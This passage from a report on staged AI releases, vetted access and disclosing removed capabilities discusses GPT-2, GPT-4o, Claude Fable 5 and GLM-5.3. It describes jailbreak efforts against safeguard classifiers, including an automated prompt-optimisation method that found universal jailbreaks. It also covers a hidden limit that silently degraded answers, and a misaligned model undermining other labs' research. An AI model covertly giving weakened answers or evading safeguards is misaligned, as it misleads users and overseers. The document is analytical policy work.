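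A lack of tools is becoming a weaker reason to skip tampering tests. *TamperBench* (2026) packages attacks and defences from many studies and measures both how harmful and how useful a model is after tampering. Testers still have to choose the attack budget, and for large models they have little evidence to guide that choice. The forum post that estimated the cost of *Deep Ignorance* notes that its author knew of no rigorous study of how the recovery cost grows with model size.

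## Releasing in stages and returning what was withheld

Tests before release can measure a model's capabilities, but not how millions of people will use it. *Staged release* lets a developer learn this gradually by offering a model or a withheld capability to more people, or with fewer restrictions, at each stage. The developer can reverse any stage except publishing the weights.

### Between closed and open

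*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for models whose developers also publish the training data, source code and documentation. It also separates downloads open to anyone from gated ones that require approval. The middle levels allow *structured access*, in which a developer provides a capability through its own interface and can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

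A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. Supporters of open weights accept this too. In a letter defending them, Microsoft (2026) grants that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Releasing the weights therefore requires stronger evidence than the earlier stages did, and those stages provide only part of it. A developer can learn from a hosted model's logs what people ask for while they are being monitored, but little about what they would build by fine-tuning the weights in private.

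### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of four sizes. The company feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released the other three sizes over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Size released (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
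| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

In May, OpenAI listed what it would consider before each step, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, signs of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and the chance that someone else would build an equivalent model. It set no threshold for any of these. It also gave research partners early access to the larger models.

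Researchers at Cornell, one of the partners, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the model sizes. The average ratings out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model. But it had already released the 774-million-parameter model by then. The largest model's gain over the 355-million-parameter model was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. Each release raised the baseline for judging the next, so the earlier releases provided part of the justification for the later ones.

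Researchers at the Middlebury Institute warned that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which OpenAI thought was too low for a platform to rely on alone. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was little reassurance, because nobody could observe what people did with the copies they had downloaded.

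Competitors also limited what the final delay could achieve. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to reproduce. For more than two months at the end of the delay, OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

### GPT-4o's images, May 2024 to March 2025

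OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a single model for text, sound and images, and showed pictures it had generated. At launch, users could give it text and images but got only text back. OpenAI said it would release the other outputs after more work on infrastructure, usability and safety. It added image generation to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, more than ten months later.

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation with an addendum to the model's system card. It said the feature carried risks that its older image generator, DALL-E 3, did not, because it could transform photographs that users uploaded and produce more realistic pictures. The safeguards included refusals by the model, checks on requests and checks on finished pictures. At launch, users couldn't edit realistic photographs of children, but they could generate images of adult public figures who hadn't opted out. OpenAI therefore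 loosened one restriction and added others when it returned the capability.

This record does not show how much of the delay was for safety, because OpenAI named three kinds of unfinished work and never said which took longest. Google had opened a comparable feature in its Gemini 2.0 Flash model to developers on 12 March 2025, so competition may explain the release date just as well as the safety work does. Because the product was hosted, OpenAI could still correct mistakes by restricting or switching off the feature at any time after launch, as Google had done with Gemini's pictures of people.

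### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to July 2026

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, that it had decided not to release the model generally because of its large increase in capabilities. The main concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 7 April that only a very restricted set of partners could use it, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

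Anthropic's condition for a general release was that it first develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 22 May, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that no company had such safeguards, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated this on 2 June. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were good enough.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but the software around them is different. Classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore released most of the model's capabilities while still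 withholding the ones that had worried it.

The evidence for the safeguards came mainly from attempts to break them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bounty programme found no *universal jailbreak*, a method that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually and relied on monitoring to catch them.

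The change was fast enough to raise suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. The filing gave the company a commercial motive but doesn't show that it lowered its standard. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, which means much of the work must have been under way on 2 June, when it wrote that the safeguards did not exist. Because Anthropic never published a measurable criterion, outsiders cannot check when it met its condition.

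Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

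Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by the company's account the bypass had given nobody a new capability. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Mythos had gone back to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies the week before.

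Anthropic could carry out the withdrawal, justified or not, and later add the new classifier only because it had kept the weights.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Two months later Z.AI prepared to give up that kind of control over GLM-5.3, which it planned to release with open weights. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners would first examine the model in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

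Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and it became better at exploiting them than the company expected. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking real software, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, the open-weight model that equalled GLM-5.3 in general ability, and 78.0 percent for the best closed model. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with closed models would therefore not have shown how much its release added to the capabilities people could download.

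Both GLM models came from the same pretrained network, and all the improvement came from later training. Z.AI could therefore have repeated the later training with fewer hacking tasks and released the result. Developers rarely have this option when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. Z.AI has not said whether it considered this, and general programming practice might have produced some of the hacking skill anyway.

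Z.AI released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, dropping the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The new licence requires companies with annual turnover above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service (凤凰网, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). This may make large hosting companies more careful, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who runs the model on rented computers.

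It is unclear what the two weeks achieved. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that work with university researchers and Chinese security firms had found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects before the launch. But the model card contains no results from the evaluation that was supposed to decide the release, and doesn't mention any change to the weights during the delay. Anthropic says maintainers need an average of about two weeks, the length of the delay, to fix one serious vulnerability. By early September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions of the model.

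### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI turned this approach into general advice. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously altered copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, to vetted users, or through an interface while considering the weights |
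| Red | A red line crossed | Suspend or postpone the release and re-evaluate |

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model called Kestrel. With its refusals intact, Kestrel completes 4 of 100 hacking tasks, which looks green. After the developer fine-tunes a copy for misuse, as an outsider could, it completes 46. The best model already available for download completes 30 after the same treatment. The developer has set its red line at breaking into a well-defended network unaided. No copy of Kestrel can do that, so Kestrel belongs in the yellow zone.

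The developer keeps the weights private, offers Kestrel through a monitored interface, and gives a version without refusals to a group of vetted defenders. It writes down two conditions for publishing the weights. The software makers must have fixed at least 80 percent of the serious flaws the defenders found, and the altered copy must complete at most five more tasks than the best downloadable rival. Five months later, the software makers have fixed 85 percent, and a rival has published a model that completes 44 tasks, which reduces Kestrel's advantage from 16 tasks to 2. Both conditions are met, so the developer moves Kestrel to green without changing its weights.

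Kestrel could also have met the second condition immediately if the developer had removed the capability and the fine-tuned copy had then completed only 32 tasks. The developer would have had to attack the reduced model as thoroughly as the original. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the training, the model's tools or the way of releasing it changes, so moving from an interface to open weights calls for a new test anyway.

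Tse and colleagues don't give numbers like the ones in this example, such as how many fixed flaws would offset a given increase in hacking ability. The yellow zone also has a structural weakness because most of its measures stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Those measures can justify delaying the release, but not the release itself. They cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing a release channel, but Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the company is partly approving its own decision.

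### Widening access as evidence comes in

Thinking Machines had proposed a similar approach in July 2026, in the post that accompanied its Inkling models. At each step, it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Access might begin with a limited group using the model through an interface, widen to monitored public use and end with open weights. A model might not reach that last stage, but the company expects that one held back today could become safe to publish later because defences have improved.

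Tse and colleagues first assign the model to a risk zone, which determines how to release it. Thinking Machines instead starts from the purpose of each stage. Defenders get early access to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted researchers examine the model's internals, because much of what people know about how easily refusals can be removed comes from work on open weights. Monitored public use then shows what kinds of misuse to expect.

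Thinking Machines also adds a stage that many release plans lack, in which the developer keeps the weights on its servers but lets outsiders fine-tune the model there. This allows more serious misuse than an ordinary interface does, but the developer can still watch for abuse and revoke access. A developer that has removed a capability can use this stage to learn, before publishing the weights, whether customers' ordinary training brings the capability back. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

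The company acknowledged that it had not worked out what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It could release Inkling without answering these questions because four outside organisations and its own tests found that the model added little to existing open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues for basing openness on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent.

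### Vetted access

*Vetted access* means giving a capability only to users who have passed a check. It lets a developer restore a withheld capability for a doctor or network defender without restoring it for everyone.

Anthropic ran several such programmes in 2026. For Project Glasswing it picked organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, presumably because a stolen login would give a thief the same access. The separate Cyber Verification Program removes certain safeguards for individual professionals who do legitimate work such as testing a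 client's network for weaknesses.

In June, Anthropic announced a programme that would give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry restrictions, while keeping its hacking restrictions. A vaccine researcher doesn't need to break into computers, so separating the permissions limits what a dishonest or careless participant could do. It also lets a developer return one capability at a time, as removable modules are meant to do inside the weights.

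OpenAI also required organisations to register to use its models that were most capable of exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. DW reported that the company had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The developer usually decides who gets access, so it can favour customers over critics and competitors. After the June order, the US government also had a say in who could use Mythos 5, and at first it approved only American organisations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators decide instead. This would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but a government can exclude people by nationality, and the June order excluded even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

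People who don't qualify can use the public version, which for Fable 5 means getting a weaker model's answers on the restricted subjects. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's public models to scan a company's code, and Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers asked. Anthropic's announcements of Glasswing don't mention any right of appeal, but refused users can also turn to open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when safeguards kept American models from helping it investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, Axios reported. Its request was legitimate, but an attacker whom the American models refused could have made the same switch.

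The programmes are also small compared with the need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for defence. Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most about 0.1% of that number.

### What the delays bought

The restricted stage of Mythos Preview has the best-documented benefits. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. Glasswing partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within weeks. All of this happened before the public could use a model of that class.

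Anthropic estimated that by 22 May, the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. Its classifiers were supposed to keep the public from using the model to find the remaining flaws, so Anthropic did not have to wait for the repairs. A developer that plans to publish weights can't rely on such classifiers and would have to decide when to release based on how many flaws have been fixed, not how many have been found.

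The stages had a less clear effect on decisions. The strongest example is Anthropic, which built the safeguards it had asked for and then reversed its decision not to release a Mythos-class model. But OpenAI in 2019 and Z.AI in 2026 both published the weights they had withheld, roughly on the schedule one would have expected at the start, and neither had said in advance what result would have stopped it. Perhaps the evidence favoured release each time. But a stage only delays release if its outcome can't change the next step, and nobody outside these companies can tell whether theirs could have.

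Even a pure delay can be useful if defenders work quickly and competitors are slow. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 appeared ten weeks later and scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's model. Anthropic's head start in finding vulnerabilities had lasted about four months, but GLM-5.3 was still well behind at exploiting them.

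## Telling users what has been removed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users that requests about hacking, biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model, with a notice each time. It also limited the model's help with developing frontier AI by weakening its answers without telling the user. AI researchers objected within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

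### The hidden limit

In its launch post, Anthropic listed the subjects its classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to the weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the list omitted AI development. Anthropic disclosed the safeguards for that subject only in Fable 5's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

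The limit applied to requests such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many computers, or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic named three ways to do this: altering the prompt before it reaches the model, using *steering vectors* (which push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs), or adding a small set of extra trained weights, as LoRA does. All three suppress the capability but leave it in the model.

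Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. For those organisations the effect could have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and these sent $k$ times the average amount of traffic, the share of their requests that Anthropic weakened would be

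$$\frac{0.0003}{0.001 \times k} = \frac{0.3}{k}$$

That is 30 percent of their requests if their traffic is average, and 3 percent if it is ten times the average. Anthropic did not publish the measurements behind its estimate, so outsiders could not tell which figure was closer.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave different reasons in different places. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised after the dispute, mainly cites the pace of AI development. The company worries about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. It adds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but that a technical limit also works on people who ignore the terms.

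After the backlash, a spokesperson said the company also wanted to protect the lead that the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, explains the limit only as a restriction on competing AI models under the company's commercial terms.

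These reasons would justify different limits. A limit meant to slow AI development would also apply to Anthropic's own researchers, and one aimed at foreign adversaries could exempt an American university. A limit on everyone except Anthropic fits the commercial reason best, though this doesn't show that the other reasons were insincere.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, in which the company with the best model agrees not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else gets access. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing. But that would last only until a competitor overtook the leader, and the competitor could use the leader's own model to do so.

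In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a company may reasonably stop customers from using its product to build a rival. But he sees a tension in the system card, where Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and did not meet the company's threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research. The two positions are compatible if a smaller acceleration is still worth keeping from competitors, but Anthropic did not say how much acceleration it had in mind.

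### The objections and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from critics, some of whom objected to the limit itself and others mainly to the secrecy. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but nobody outside the company could check what its classifier caught. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

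Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was also appalled. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters on hacking and biology were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden limit was the damaging part.

The uncertainty also affected people Anthropic did not want to hinder. Much AI safety research involves training or modifying language models, which is close to the restricted work. According to the LessWrong post, almost none of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, which made them very hesitant to use Fable 5. This was an informal survey of friends, taken within a day of the launch.

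On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's longer explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that more harmless requests would trigger the safeguard while it improved the classifier.

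The reversal did not satisfy people who opposed the limit itself. Willison, for example, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list at the front. The rewritten passage on safeguards describes only the visible version and omits the 0.03 percent estimate, though a later section on the model's welfare still mentions the hidden version. Anyone who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or rely on people who quoted it.

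### How the limit works now

The limit is still in force and also applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training across many computers, the design of machine learning chips, and low-level software for certain non-standard chips. The last example wasn't in the June card and fits the national security reason.

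In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they can reword the request or send it to another model. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a request to be flagged. Users can't tell from the notice which passage was responsible.

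Companies that use Claude through the programming interface get a refusal by default, with the category "frontier_llm". They can arrange for another model to answer instead, and the response then names that model. Anthropic sends this information to the company's software, so whether the app's users see it depends on how the company built the app. A refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so software that checks only for errors could show its user an empty reply.

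Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for requests that this classifier blocks before the model has answered, whereas blocked hacking requests are free at that stage. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It justifies the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, AI development is among the categories with the fewest false positives. In June it had warned that visibility would lead to more false positives. It has published no false-positive rates, so the hidden version may still have been more precise, but any loss of precision from visibility seems to have been manageable.

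### The case for silence

The best argument for hiding a limit is that every notice gives an attacker feedback. The LessWrong post cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automatically improves prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. The method found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. If the model gives a slightly worse answer instead of a notice, the attacker doesn't get that feedback and must judge the quality of each reply.

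Secrecy can also benefit ordinary users. A developer that expects people to probe a classifier has to make it trigger on a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. Mowshowitz considers the hidden limit unacceptable, but he thinks it was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers people received.

It is unclear how long the secret would have held. One commenter on LessWrong expected a well-funded attacker to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with. Neither had tested their claim. Some of the restricted work has results that are easy to measure, such as the speed of training software, which would help an attacker notice. Anthropic had also announced the limit in the system card, so attackers knew to look for it.

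The LessWrong post also argues that if hidden limits are harder to get around, Anthropic had more reason to use them for hacking and biology, where misuse could do more immediate harm. But Anthropic chose visible limits in those areas.

### What silence costs

A user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak may act on it. For example, a researcher who asks for help with a new training method and gets poor code may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. If a notice explained that the model's help was limited, the researcher could ask another model or write the code without help.

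Hidden limits can distort published measurements in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0 percent. Anthropic reported that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, which gave readers a likely explanation for the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models also records refusals and their categories. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answers instead, outside testers would have had no refusals to record and would probably have attributed the lower score to the model itself.

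Users also cannot report mistakes if they are not told that a limit has been applied. After the reversal, a commenter on LessWrong described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told. Because the commenter was told, Anthropic could hear about a probable false positive. Without such reports, a developer has less information for improving its classifier and could widen the limit without anyone noticing.

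Mowshowitz argues that a hidden limit makes people distrust many more requests than it affects. If it affects 0.03 percent of requests but people worry about it in 3 percent, they worry about 100 times as many requests as it affects. He would prefer a visible limit that triggered ten times as often. The 3 percent figure is only an illustration, but the safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 are an example of this distrust.

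A hidden limit can also conceal real misbehaviour. In the same system card, Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. A customer who noticed Fable 5 giving subtly bad advice about a training pipeline could not have known whether the cause was the safeguard or the model acting against its instructions. It is also hard to weaken only the intended ability. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though the launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

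These drawbacks outweigh the benefit in Fable 5's case, especially since a developer can deter attackers in other ways. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, and Mowshowitz suggests banning accounts or approving users in advance.

### Existence, timing and mechanism

A developer can disclose that a limit exists, when it applies, and how it works, and each disclosure carries different risks. In June Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed, though only deep in the system card, and described the general methods behind it. It did not tell users when the limit applied, which was the information they needed most while working.

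A developer should always announce that a limit exists, in the place where people decide whether to use the model. This helps attackers very little and lets everyone else choose a suitable tool. Telling users when the limit applies does help attackers, but in a hosted product, not telling them is usually worse. The developer can reasonably keep details of the mechanism private, such as the classifier's threshold and training examples, because users rarely need them and outside auditors can examine them in confidence.

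A developer that releases open weights can't rely on keeping the mechanism private, because outsiders can inspect the file, as Hu and colleagues did when they found the abnormal rows in Chameleon. Vague wording, such as Meta's conflicting descriptions of the missing image output, therefore mostly misleads honest users.

### Notice, switch or silent change

Developers have three main ways of handling a request for a withheld capability.

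| Form | What the user gets | What the user learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit notice | No answer | That a limit applies, and ideally why | Interrupts legitimate work |
| Labelled switch | An answer from a weaker model | That a limit applies, and which model answered | The other model may behave differently |
| Silent change | A weakened answer | Nothing | The user can't allow for it or report it |

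A labelled switch to another model is often the most useful option for a hosted model, because many people whose requests trigger a limit by mistake need only a competent answer. The developer still has to test the models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that falling back to other models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the weaker models were less well aligned. The weaker models were also less able to help someone do harm.

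Users can object to a broad limit even when it is clearly labelled. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, users complained that it switched to Opus 4.8 far too often, according to it-daily's *False Positives*. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology limit so that Fable 5 could answer more everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also lists what remains restricted, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. It says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research, so biologists can decide not to rely on it.

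Removing knowledge from an open-weight model can have the same effect as a silent change, even if the developer intended no secrecy. A model that never learned medicine may still answer medical questions, and one such model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Refusal training can also work on filtered models. It adds little protection, but ordinary users can tell from a refusal that the model lacks the knowledge.

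### What the law requires

The main laws on AI documentation mostly cover what a model can do and how people may use it. None has a general requirement that developers list the capabilities they have removed.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the contents, including the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also mentions the model's capabilities, but the statute doesn't list these as a separate item. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 covers output type in one sentence stating that the model outputs text only. A developer that had switched off a model's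 image output could comply by writing the same sentence.

The item on restrictions is more relevant to Fable 5's hidden limit. A developer would have to report a ban on developing competing models, because it restricts what users may do, but the wording doesn't clearly cover weakening the model's answers, which restricts the model itself.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the disclosures to regulators under the EU AI Act. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models. The documentation must cover the types of input and output and the methods used to curate the training data, including filtering. It must also give those companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A removed capability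 is arguably a limitation, so of these laws, the Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose removals, though only to businesses and not to the public. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The standard documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has entries for the types of input a model accepts and the output it produces, but no separate entry for an output the developer has disabled.

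New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those duties concern severe harm, so a developer could fulfil both without telling users that it had removed an ordinary function such as image generation.

These laws will seldom require an outsider who re-enables a function to document the change. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a typical recovery takes. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might need further legislation. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.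 Anole's recovery of Chameleon's image output took about 0.0005 percent of Chameleon's training compute.

The original developer is still responsible for documenting its own release, but it may not know that an altered copy exists. Who has to pay if the altered copy causes damage depends on liability law and the facts of the case, and these documentation rules don't settle it.

### A sample notice

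Since the law leaves this gap, a developer has to decide what to tell the public. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a short section on content restrictions that is a good starting point. It names cybersecurity and life sciences as restricted subjects, describes what a blocked request returns, and warns that refusals are much more common than with earlier Claude models. It would be even better if it also listed AI development.

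The notice below is for a fictional open-weight model called Heron, which its developer also offers through an app. Full test results and instructions for restoring removed capabilities belong in the internal removal record.

> **What Heron leaves out**
>
> *Version 1.1, 4 December 2026*
>
> We filtered detailed material about dangerous viruses out of Heron's training data because it could help someone make a biological weapon. This affects both our app and the weights you can download.
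>
> Our app shows a notice when a question falls within this subject. If you run Heron yourself, you will not see one, and the model may give a confident but wrong answer. Do not use it for virology research or laboratory work. On our tests of general biology and medicine, it scored within two points of an unfiltered model.
>
> Further training can bring some of this knowledge back. Heron stayed below our limit after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of virology, and we have not tested longer training. If someone has modified your copy, this notice may no longer describe it.
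>
> We do not publish the filter's exact settings. To report a harmless question that our app blocked, or to ask about access for research, use the contact form on our website.
>
> *Change since version 1.0: the app no longer blocks questions about routine vaccinations.*

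## Keeping a record from which the capability can be restored

A developer may want a removed capability back years later, when the people who removed it have left the company. Their successors will need a *removal record*, a file that describes what was removed, why and how, what effect the removal had, and how to reverse it. No recognised standard for such records exists. Existing formats for documenting models and software cover some of this information, mainly which file was derived from which, but none of the main ones has a field for a removed capability.

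### What existing formats capture

Developers most often document a model in a model card, which usually covers intended uses, limitations, training data and test results, though each developer decides what to include. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) attributes the large number of models that nobody can reuse to poor documentation and the lack of a standard for model cards, and works with an early draft of such a standard. Even a thorough card describes only the released model, so someone who reads that a model outputs text can't tell whether it never learned to draw or the developer stopped it from drawing. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights, but they don't ask for a record of removals.

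A *software bill of materials* is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. Companies use it, for example, to find out which of their products contain a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 elements that such an inventory should contain for an AI system. Several of them belong in a removal record too, including a checksum of the weights file, the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned, and the tools that filtered the data. A developer could mention a removal under "known limitations", but is not prompted to. No element covers scores before and after a removal, or how to reverse it.

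Two widely used formats let computers read these inventories. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) includes a "pedigree", which describes where a component came from and how someone altered it, and a "formulation", which describes the steps that produced it, such as how a developer trained a model. The CycloneDX website lists pedigree fields for a component's ancestors, descendants, variants and individual changes. The other format, SPDX, describes relationships between pairs of files, such as when one file is a descendant or variant of another, or a patch for it. The relationship closest to a removal is "hasDeletedFile", which would suit a removable module stored in its own file, but not unlearning, which changes numbers inside a file that remains. A developer could build a removal record on either format, but would have to add the fields about the capability itself.

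Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, keep a version history that records who changed which file and when. The history shows that a weights file changed, but not which capability the model lost. It also usually begins with the released version, because the developer removed the capability before uploading anything. If a developer uploads the full model by mistake and then replaces it, the old version normally stays in the history, where anyone with access can download it.

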